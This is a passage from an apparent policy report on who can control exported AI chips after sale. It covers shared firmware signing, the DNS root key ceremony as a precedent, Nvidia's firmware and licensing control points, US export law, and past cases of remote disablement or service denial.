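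Two-party signing would not help a state that feared a cut-off, because Nvidia could still withhold updates and Malaysia could not issue them with its signature alone. If the firmware also expired, either party could stop the chips by refusing to sign a replacement. The arrangement suits an importing state best when updates are voluntary, because the chips then keep running even if the two sides disagree.

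### The internet's root key as a precedent

A shared procedure already protects the root key-signing key, a cryptographic master key relied on worldwide. It belongs to the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The top level of this system, the root zone, is a list that directs computers to the operators of .com, .de and every other top-level domain. The key lets computers detect a forged copy of that list.

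The master key signs a set of other keys, and Verisign, an American company, uses one of those to sign the list. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares a file with the next quarter's keys a month or two before each key signing ceremony. It sends the file to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names. ICANN's affiliate PTI operates the master key.

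At the ceremony, staff take the device holding the master key out of a safe. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside "crypto officers" to activate it. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. In the terms used above, k is 3 and n is 7, so five officers would have to refuse to take part to block a ceremony. Seven other outsiders each hold a share of a backup secret, and any five of them can restore the secret. Each signature made at a ceremony is valid for at most 21 days, so operators need a steady supply of new ones.

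The United States once had formal authority over this system. When the root key came into use, ICANN managed it on behalf of the US Commerce Department, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Some Republicans in Congress objected, and four US states asked a court to stop the transfer. A federal judge refused, and the government's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

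A home state has therefore given up a formal power over infrastructure that other countries use, and the infrastructure kept working. But the outside officers had taken part in ceremonies since 2010, six years before the American role ended, so requiring several people to activate a key did not by itself free it from a government's authority.

The comparison fails in several other ways. Crypto officers guard the use of the key but do not vote on the contents of the root zone, whereas an approver of chip rules would judge the rules themselves. Requested changes to the root zone are validated by PTI and implemented by another organisation, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). The officers are also private individuals, and the US government insisted in 2014 that governments should not take over, but Aarne and Petrie would give the keys to governments.

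The root key is also subject to US law, because ICANN is a US organisation and the two facilities that hold the key are in California and Virginia. The officers hold keys to safe-deposit boxes, but the cards that activate the device stay in the building, and IANA's policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard, so most of the protection comes from safes, witnesses and procedure. One government would find it much harder to coerce five states that each kept a private key on its own territory.

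The US government also gave up less in 2016, when it ended its oversight of the internet's root zone, than it would by sharing control of AI chips. Its role was largely procedural, and deleting a country's domain would have provoked other states to set up a rival system. Network operators can trust a different root key by editing a settings file, but an AI chip's owner cannot, because the hardware determines which keys the chip accepts.

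The root key's history is most useful for showing how long a change can be delayed. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group, ICANN prepared in 2020 to replace the key in 2021, but the keyholders could not travel during the pandemic. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the device holding it was nearing the end of its life. The next key was ready in 2024, and IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) gave software makers more than two years to prepare for it. ICANN scheduled the change for 11 October 2026, five years later than first planned. By July, over 95% of the systems that reported their status had accepted the new key, according to ICANN.

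Routine signing continued throughout, with remote attendance, and approvers who signed at home would avoid the travel problem. They would still have to replace keys when one leaked or a government fell, and millions of chips would have to be updated to accept the new ones. The policy also requires IANA to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is much too long for chip security because attackers may exploit a serious firmware flaw within days.

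### Why a home state might share control or keep it

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) says the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many importing states will not accept one country holding that leverage. Ansari adds that nobody has designed a shared alternative in detail. The obvious objection to sharing control is that no home state would agree to it, since it would lose the leverage that other states resent.

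Shared control would weaken American enforcement. Suppose US officials traced 5,000 smuggled chips to China and wanted new firmware to stop chips from running there. If all five approvers had to sign, China could block the update. If only four had to sign, the update could pass without China, but every other approver would have to agree. American policy is moving away from shared control, since the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Secretary change the requirements alone.

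Security fixes are a harder problem. Nvidia can sign a fix as soon as it is ready, but five governments would want to read it first, and their intelligence agencies would learn about the flaw before most operators had repaired it. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only one not bound by them. A faster procedure for urgent fixes would be easy to abuse, because the same file could include a new restriction. It would be fairly safe only for changes that cannot carry code, such as a new value for a number within agreed limits.

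The arguments for shared control include sales, trust and wider exports. Petrie and colleagues expect governments to require flexHEG-like security first for exports to less trusted countries, which could open markets that export controls now restrict. Gomes argues that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to different rules in every country. Both are good reasons to build verification into chips, but neither requires the United States to share the signing key, because Washington could demand the same hardware and keep sole control of its rules.

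Only the argument from trust supports sharing the key itself, and for now it gives vendors little commercial reason to do so. Licensed sales to China were a small share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, and other buyers have accepted American oversight to get chips. As long as customers compete for every chip Nvidia can make, the company loses few sales to worries about future firmware. If supply caught up with demand, or Huawei offered a comparable chip, an importing state could ask, as a condition of purchase, that updates also carry its signature.

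The United States would gain most from sharing control if rival producers did the same. A ruleset that covered only American chips would give China a vote on Nvidia's products and the United States nothing in return. If it also covered Chinese chips, each side could stop the other from relaxing the rules alone. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rival blocs, both would keep to an agreement if an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, if the first to break the agreement had at most a 75% chance of winning, and if neither valued victory at much more than 1.5 times the present balance of power. Those conditions are plausible but hard to measure, and a government confident of winning would reject at least one of them.

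Aarne and Petrie doubt that binding rules are the best form for such an agreement. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could respond at once if the other cheated. Petrie and colleagues add that states might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty. The home state could also leave gradually by returning to making advanced chips without the shared rules, though updates to chips it had already sold would still need the approvers' signatures. This option makes joining less risky for the United States but less reassuring for importers, who would have no vote on the rules for its next generation of chips.

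The technology is also far from ready. Ansari gives cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties the lowest of four feasibility ratings, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who would sign or what would happen if a signer did not respond. Approving rule changes a few times a year would be easier than approving every large training run, but it would raise the same questions. Ansari cites an estimate that enforcement hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that by then more countries may be making advanced chips, and the United States would have less to offer in exchange for an agreement.

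Washington could leave the decision on shared control until after the hardware for it existed. A vendor could build chips that can count several signatures but ship them with one authorised signer. Later, a single update could add other states to the list and raise k, the number of signatures required. The home state would have to sign that update. If the update also required unanimous approval for every later change to the list, the home state could not take back sole control without the new approvers' consent. Before the update, an importing state would have only a promise of shared control.

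## What a vendor or its home state can change today

Nvidia can stop supplying firmware to a foreign customer, and US law can require it to. But nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia can disable an H100 or B200 in another country if the operator declines its updates. The shutdown that China fears is therefore mainly a future capability, although Nvidia already sells products with several of the parts a shutdown would need.

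### Control points on current chips

After a sale, Nvidia still controls the GPU's firmware, the driver, the licences for virtual GPUs and the online services used for attestation. A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU assigned to one virtual machine, which lets several users work on the same chip.

| Control point | Who must act before a change takes effect | If the operator refuses | In an isolated data centre |
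|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | The operator installs it and restarts the server | The old version keeps running | Staff would have to carry the update in |
| Driver, with the firmware inside it | The operator installs it | The old version keeps running, but newer AI software may not work with it | Staff would have to carry the update in |
| Virtual-GPU licence | Nvidia can decline to issue one | Without a licence, performance falls in stages | A local server or file works, but the licences still come from Nvidia |
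| Attestation services | Nvidia alone | The chip keeps running, but others may not trust it | The operator needs a local copy of Nvidia's data |

Gu and colleagues traced how the H100's internal processors communicate and found that the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip, exchanges messages only with the driver. A command from Nvidia to this processor would therefore have to pass through software that the operator runs on its server.

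Administrators can also install firmware through the server's management controller, a small computer they can reach over a network. According to Nvidia, this requires the controller's address, a user name and a password. Nvidia would not normally have these, but a foreign contractor that runs the data centre might. An importing state should therefore care who administers its servers as well as who signs their firmware.

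One update can cover the whole GPU tray on H100 and H200 servers, as it can on B200 servers. The command in Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* also updates the external security controllers and the switches that connect the GPUs.

A routine release can change who may approve later software. Nvidia's July 2026 release for these servers added a 2023 Microsoft key to the start-up checks on the server's main processors. Whoever holds that key can authorise changes to the list of signers whose software the server will start. This was ordinary maintenance, because Microsoft's older keys were due to expire in 2026, but an operator who read only the GPU notes would have missed it.

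Operators can inspect more of the driver than of the firmware. Since May 2022, Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open-source GPU kernel modules for Linux*. But GPUs that have a GPU System Processor, which runs closed firmware, now use it by default for some tasks that the driver traditionally performed, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*. Nvidia's stated reason is speed. The processor has a wide range of functions. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to it.

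The same researchers reported several security weaknesses to Nvidia, mostly leaks of information about messages between the server and the GPU. They reported no kill switch, but they were studying whether the H100 protects its users' data, and they could not read the closed firmware. They also scanned about 4.2 million control addresses on an H100 in confidential-computing mode, which hides data from the server's administrators, and 1,042 returned non-zero values. Nvidia publishes no full description of what such addresses do. The scan helps explain why outsiders find it hard to rule out a backdoor, though it is not evidence of one.

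Virtual-GPU licences come closest to the operating licence that importing states fear. Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* says that an unlicensed virtual machine starts at full capability, then loses performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists restrictions that include a limit of three frames per second and the loss of CUDA. The restrictions end when the machine obtains a licence.

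This system also works without an internet connection. Nvidia offers a licence server that runs inside the customer's data centre. Staff download licences from Nvidia's portal and upload them to the server by hand. More recent versions let a single machine on an isolated network use a licence file installed on it.

However, the guide covers software for virtual desktops, applications and graphics workstations. A data centre that trains AI models on whole GPUs does not need these licences. The restrictions also come from software, so they are not evidence that Nvidia could disable the chip itself.

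Nvidia recommends its own cloud service for attestation and calls it the "most secure" option in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, it checks a report from the GPU and returns a signed token, which other programs can use to decide whether to trust the chip. A customer can run this check locally instead, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that it still needs Nvidia's online services, so it fails on an isolated network.

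Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of the data needed for attestation on the customer's premises. It is meant for isolated sites and for states that restrict where data may go, and customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. If Nvidia ended that agreement or revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU could still compute, because the user decides after the attestation check whether to put it into its ready state. But a cloud company might lose clients who send data only to GPUs that pass the check.

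### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted what buyers could do with its chips at least once, on consumer graphics cards. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, while other uses would keep their full speed (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia launched a separate line of mining processors at the same time, so it also had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

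According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia had told journalists that the card's Ethereum mining limit was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware had to complete a secure exchange. Signature checks stopped users from replacing the driver or the firmware with an altered version.

Nvidia itself undid much of the limit within a month, when it released a developer driver in March 2021 that mistakenly included internal code removing the limit in some configurations. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day, enough to repay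 its $329 list price in about two months, so miners had good reason to keep the driver.

Nvidia could repair the Ethereum mining limit only on cards it had not yet made. From mid-May, new RTX 3060s needed a newer driver. Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) made an "educated guess" that Nvidia had burned fuses in the new chips to make them reject older start-up firmware, and that the newer firmware required the newer driver. This would be a form of rollback protection. Nvidia did not label the revised cards, so buyers could not tell from the box which version they were getting.

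Nvidia was more open when it extended the limit to three other models. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that new cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that the limit would not apply to "cards already purchased". PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* had reported the same assurance in February.

The case shows that Nvidia can make a chip recognise one kind of computation and slow it down. Nvidia chose not to try this on chips its customers already owned, so its ability to do that remains unproven. A similar limit on AI training would be harder to design, because Ethereum mining followed one published algorithm, whereas AI training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which scientific simulations and everyday AI services also use. A limit that slowed most training runs would probably slow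 some of those too.

### What US export law can forbid

US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. BIS's *Part 736* lists ten general prohibitions, which cover later shipments between foreign countries and, in many cases, transfers within one country.

The tenth prohibition bars anyone from selling, moving, financing, using or servicing an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. If Nvidia learned that smugglers had brought a server to Johor, it could not lawfully repair that server, and supplying firmware for it would very likely count as servicing. An owner who knows about the violation is also barred from using the server, although US officials could not enforce this in Malaysia without Malaysian help.

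BIS can also deny American exports to owners who bought their chips lawfully, or require a licence for anything sold to them. Nvidia must obey the conditions on its own licences. Under the seventh prohibition, Americans may not provide a service that they know will support military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries, even if the equipment falls outside US export rules. BIS can also apply this ban without a new public rule, by informing a company that its work would have this effect.

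The rules treat sending software abroad as an export, so a new licence requirement can cover firmware released next month for a chip sold three years ago. Published source code is generally exempt, which would protect access to the open part of Nvidia's Linux driver but not to the closed firmware.

Some exceptions let repairs continue without a licence. *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows companies to replace parts one for one. Another exception covers software updates that only correct errors, if they go to the original recipient and add no new functions. Whether either applies to a particular AI server depends on the chip, the country and the user. BIS states that no exception applies to several of the prohibitions, including the seventh and the tenth. BIS can also narrow the exceptions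 that an importing state relies on.

Under settled law, BIS can forbid servicing and updates. A ban's effect on firmware is less certain, because a banned customer might get the file from someone else.

### Whether US law could compel an update

None of the ten prohibitions requires a company to write or ship anything. BIS might still get Nvidia to restrict chips it has already sold by making that a condition of approving new exports. Whether export law allows such a condition is untested, and the question might never reach a court if Nvidia wanted the licences badly enough. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences, although many lawyers doubted that this was legal.

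The closest public precedent for ordering a company to write and sign software is from February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system with weaker passcode protection and sign it, because the phone accepted only software with Apple's signature. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

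Apple objected, partly because it saw an order to write code as compelled speech. Later that month, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request about another phone. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no appeals court settled the question.

An order to restrict chips abroad would go further than the order the FBI sought for the iPhone. The FBI already had the phone, and its legal owner, the attacker's employer, had agreed to the search. A foreign data centre would own its chips and object. The court would also need an existing case to support its order, perhaps a government action to confiscate smuggled chips. It is hard to see what that case would be for chips that Nvidia had sold lawfully.

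Government lawyers might turn to emergency powers instead, though any argument for using them this way is conjecture. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, to "direct and compel" some dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Lawyers could argue that updating a Chinese-owned GPU is such a dealing. But presidents have used the law mainly to freeze assets and block transactions, and making a company damage its customer's property would go far beyond that. The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks even less suitable, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence.

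A secret update could also be illegal in the United States, where computer-crime law forbids anyone to send code that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The law covers many computers abroad, so Nvidia could face prosecution at home as well as in the importing state if it disabled a customer's chips on its own initiative. The law exempts lawfully authorised work by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, which might protect Nvidia if it cooperated with one of them. But no public law clearly lets an agency force an unwilling chip company to disable chips. The Chip Security Act would not change this, since it would require exporters to verify where chips had gone, not to disable them.

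### What shared signing would leave with the vendor

If several states had to sign every firmware release, Nvidia could no longer change the firmware on its own. It would still write the firmware and drivers, supply spare parts and design the next generation of chips, and the US government could order it to stop doing any of these for a particular country.

Drivers would be the most awkward case. Because they carry firmware, the approvers might have to sign several times a year to keep ordinary software working. The approvers would have no control over the closed CUDA components that run on the server's main processors, because chips do not check signatures on those. Nvidia could put a restriction in those components without asking the approvers, much as it put part of the mining limit in a driver, though an operator could still refuse the new version.

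If Nvidia stopped supplying drivers and security patches altogether, engineers abroad could adapt the published part of the driver, but they would struggle to fix flaws in firmware whose source code they had never seen.

A shortage of spare parts would gradually shrink a large data centre. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 unexpected interruptions caused by faults in the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a data centre would have about one such fault a year for every 11 GPUs, though restarting clears some faults. If 5% of the GPUs needed replacing each year and no replacements arrived, a data centre that began with 10,000 would have about 8,600 working after three years. It could stockpile spares, but that would mean buying expensive chips and leaving them idle. Buying parts from Taiwan or South Korea might not help, because BIS's third prohibition covers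 some foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

Losing Nvidia's technical support would hurt most while engineers were setting up a new data centre or looking for a fault that affected thousands of connected chips. An experienced operator could eventually manage without it, but a country building its first large AI data centre might lose months.

Refusing to sell the next generation of chips would be the strongest measure against a country that wants to train leading AI models. Petrie and Aarne, drawing on work by the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The old chips would still work, and a hospital or ministry using them for routine tasks might hardly notice the refusal. But a national AI company would fall behind, even if its government could veto every firmware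 update.

Sharing Nvidia's signing key would also not affect other companies' firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make components for each AI accelerator, so a government that wanted to add controls would not necessarily need help from the chip's main designer. An importing state would therefore have to ask which components a shared-signing agreement covered.

### How well the evidence supports each power

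Withholding has the firmest basis of the four powers. BIS can forbid firmware updates and repairs under its existing rules, and Nvidia's virtual-GPU software already stops CUDA from working without a licence. Nvidia has not, however, demonstrated a licence check that would stop a whole AI chip.

A vendor could plausibly change the rules on chips that are already abroad, as long as operators install its updates. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining shows that it can build a restriction into new products, but there is no public evidence that it can force one onto an operator who refuses the update.

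BIS can single out a company by denying it exports or services. Singling out individual chips through firmware is also plausible, because each H100 has its own identity key, but nobody has published an example.

Nvidia has shown that it can monitor chips through Fleet Intelligence, which depends on software that the operator runs. No public evidence supports the claims that its chips secretly report to Nvidia or contain a hidden kill switch.

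These judgements could change quickly. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software changes the fastest way to add controls to AI chips, because they require no new hardware.

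## Past uses of remote control and service denial across borders

No public record shows a vendor or its home state disabling AI chips in another country. The best evidence on whether they would comes from other products whose makers keep some control after sale. Some companies have used that control against customers or thieves. In other cases, a manufacturer or government could probably use such control, but nobody has shown that it ever did.

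| Case | Type | Who acted | How firm is the evidence? | Did service return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 consoles, 2010 | Pushed code | Sony | Sony announced it | No |
| Farm machinery taken from Ukraine, 2022 | Remote disablement | Probably the Ukrainian dealer | One unnamed businessman | No sign of it |
| Chinese solar inverters, 2024 | Remote disablement | Someone in China | Press report, few details | Unclear |
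| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Withheld service | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Both companies confirm it | Yes, within days |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | Withheld service | Microsoft or the court, after US sanctions | The loss is certain, the actor disputed | No sign of it |
| ASML machines in Taiwan, 2024 | Unused capability | Nobody | Unnamed sources | – |
| F-35 fighter jets, 2025 | Unused capability | Nobody | The Pentagon denies having a switch | – |
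| Yutong buses in Norway, 2025 | Unused capability | Nobody | The operator tested a bus | – |

### New code and remote locks

The PlayStation 3 originally let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. In April 2010 Sony released an update that removed this feature, which customers had paid for. Sony cited security, and no government had asked for the change. Owners could refuse the update, but they then lost access to Sony's online network and to new games that required the update.

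The US Air Force, one of the foreign customers, had bought more than a thousand of the consoles to build a cheap supercomputer. It didn't need the games network, so it could keep the old software. But if a console broke, Sony would return it from repair with the new software, which made it useless for the supercomputer. Similarly, an operator of Nvidia chips could decline an unwelcome update for years and then receive a replacement part with the new firmware.

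In the best-known story of remote disablement, Russian troops stole 27 machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol in spring 2022. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but then found that someone had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister reported this for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, citing a Ukrainian businessman.

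Accounts differ on who locked the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits Agrotek, the Ukrainian dealer that had lost them. The Drive noted that reports did not say who was responsible, though John Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly. If Agrotek did it, the owner was locking its own property, much like the lost-phone feature that Nvidia's security chief distinguished from a kill switch. Either way, the case shows that a stolen machine can be unusable to a thief hundreds of miles away. US officials who want to stop chip smuggling would like the same result.

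In the same way, paying customers may have lost the use of their solar inverters, which convert current from solar panels for use on the grid. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, but it could not establish how many. The incident led to a dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark, so a commercial quarrel seems a more likely cause than an order from Beijing.

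Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. It relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the manufacturers. A hidden radio could carry a shutdown command past a network's defences, but the report did not show that anyone had sent such a command.

### Nayara and the court in The Hague

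On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds a large stake. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Staff lost access to Outlook and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it also could not reach its own data, despite "fully paid-up licences".

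Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, so a foreign software company had disrupted a business of national importance. The refinery also reduced its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

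Nayara sued, and the Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within days and Nayara dropped the case, as Thyagarajan reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, and Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU.

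There is no public sign that an EU official told Microsoft to disconnect Nayara. Nayara called the suspension Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Microsoft quickly restored service while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests that it had a choice. Neither India nor Microsoft's home state had imposed the sanctions. An importing state therefore has to consider pressure from any large market where its vendor does business, as well as from the vendor's own government.

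The Indian court could help because Microsoft has a subsidiary in India and no US law barred the service. If US export rules had forbidden it, Microsoft would have risked US penalties by obeying the court.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. On 15 May the Associated Press reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

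Microsoft (2025) acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but said that it had never suspended its services to the court. It did not say who had disconnected Khan. In June its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial without explaining what had happened, and the court would not comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records another Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, telling MPs in February 2026 that the decision had been the ICC's. When an MP said that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions, Milward replied "We did", then added that the ICC switches its own users on and off.

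Both sides agree that Khan lost his account because of American sanctions and that the rest of the court kept its services. The case matters to an importing state even if the ICC closed the account itself, perhaps to protect everyone else's access. The threat of losing a supplier would then have been enough, without Microsoft having to act.

Another supplier, the Dutch cloud and secure email provider ProcoliX, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026 because it feared American sanctions, Antipov reported. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution, and ProcoliX is not an American company.

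The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court on 9 October 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). But on the same day the Treasury issued a licence for "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software", one of four listed in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026). A broader licence to keep the court running lasts 180 days, until early April 2027. The software licence has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026).

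The US government could therefore legally have cut off the court's American software but chose not to. The Treasury can withdraw the licence, so the court's use of any American software still depends on the US government continuing to allow it.

### Switches that nobody has used

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan is a major customer. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that both companies had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan (republished by TechCentral, 2024). When the Dutch government asked about this threat, ASML reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely, according to two unnamed sources in the Bangkok Post's version of the article.

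ASML might not need a remote shutdown switch. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, each machine costs over €200 million and would stop without specialist technicians, who would probably leave Taiwan in an invasion. Withholding technicians would have much the same effect as a shutdown command, though more slowly. AI chips need far less maintenance, so withdrawing support from a data centre would take much longer to have an effect.

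The F-35 fighter jet has prompted a similar debate among America's allies. In March 2025 rumours spread that the Pentagon could switch off exported jets. On 18 March the F-35 programme office replied, "There is no kill switch," in a statement that Lockheed Martin reproduced in *There Is No Kill Switch*. Neither the office nor Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, is neutral, but nobody has produced evidence against the denial.

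Even if the denial is true, F-35 buyers would still depend on the United States. According to National Security Journal, it controls the jet's spare parts, software network and mission data files. A mission data file describes enemy radars and other targets, and helps the pilot choose a route where the jet is hard to detect. The analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted in Gizmodo, calls it the jet's "electronic battle manual". An F-35 with an old file can still fly, but its pilot is in more danger each time an enemy changes its radars. A chip that stopped receiving firmware updates would be in a similar position.

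TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* adds that Lockheed Martin keeps important rights to the jet's technical data, which limits what buyers can do for themselves. A Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, has suggested that operators could "jailbreak" the jet's software like an iPhone's. TWZ could not tell whether he was describing a real option or speaking figuratively.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and did not deliver the jets Turkey had ordered. The US government announced the decision publicly and gave its reasons, and it needed no hidden switch to withhold the jets.

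European authorities have the same fear about Chinese products. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. The access included the battery and power controls, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates.

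Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused this access, according to ScandAsia. Telegrafi's *'Alarm' in Norway as Chinese-made buses can reportedly be stopped remotely* reported that Yutong said it "strictly complies" with local laws. Advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway later presented findings that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, according to Newsday. These findings may be compatible with Ruter's, because Ruter also said that nobody could drive the bus remotely, and cutting the power is easier than steering. But they make it less certain that Yutong could use the access Ruter found to shut down a bus.

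Like Nvidia's customers in China, Ruter had bought a machine that worked well and then had to ask what the maker might later send to it. Movia, a Danish operator with similar buses, said the Norwegian advisers saw a problem with all vehicles containing such electronics, whatever their origin. Governments tend to be less troubled when a friendly party controls the switch. ASML's reported ability to disable machines in Taiwan reassured officials in The Hague, whereas Ruter notified the Norwegian authorities about the same ability in a Chinese bus.

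### What the cases say about vendors and states

Withheld service is better documented than secret interference. Microsoft confirmed that it had restored Nayara's services and that Khan had lost access, while the reports of remote locks rest largely on unnamed sources. Sony's update is the only clear example of a company pushing code to customers' machines, and Sony announced it in advance. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining was also public and applied only to new cards. None of the eight cases shows a government ordering a company to change software on a foreign customer's machine.

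There is also no public order to disconnect Nayara or to close Khan's account. The EU and the United States published sanctions with penalties for violations and left companies and customers to work out what to stop. Those at risk of a penalty have reason to stop too much rather than too little. A chip vendor might therefore withhold firmware from a customer before the US government asked it to, because its lawyers were unsure what a new rule meant.

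These cases are not a fair sample, because the public is most likely to learn about the ones that cause obvious trouble. A refiner whose email stops working will complain and perhaps sue, but a data centre whose chips become 5% slower after an update may blame a bug. If detection is poor, the lack of known covert changes is weak evidence that vendors have made none. To use an invented figure, if outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of discovering each covert change, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that they had missed all of the first ten.

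A dispute within Poland shows how hidden code can be discovered. In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after a rival workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who reported in 2023 that the trains' software contained conditions for locking them, including some based on the locations of competing workshops. Newag denies adding the code. The researchers examined the software only because the trains had stopped, and if a lock were meant for use in a war, nobody would have that reason to look for it until the war began.

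For the same reason, a state's restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis. The reported plan for ASML's machines concerns an invasion of Taiwan, which has not happened. How Washington treated the ICC's software in 2026 would give a Chinese planner little evidence of whether it would disable AI chips during such a war.

### Whether reputation restrains vendors

Vendors reply that turning their products against customers would destroy their own business. Milward told MPs that if Microsoft "started willingly cutting off our customers", it would not last long. This is plausible for decisions that a company makes freely but, as the MP Charlie Maynard objected, much less reassuring about decisions that its home state forces on it. A vendor that disobeyed a US order would risk immediate prosecution, while any customers it lost by obeying would take several years to leave,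 if they could leave at all.

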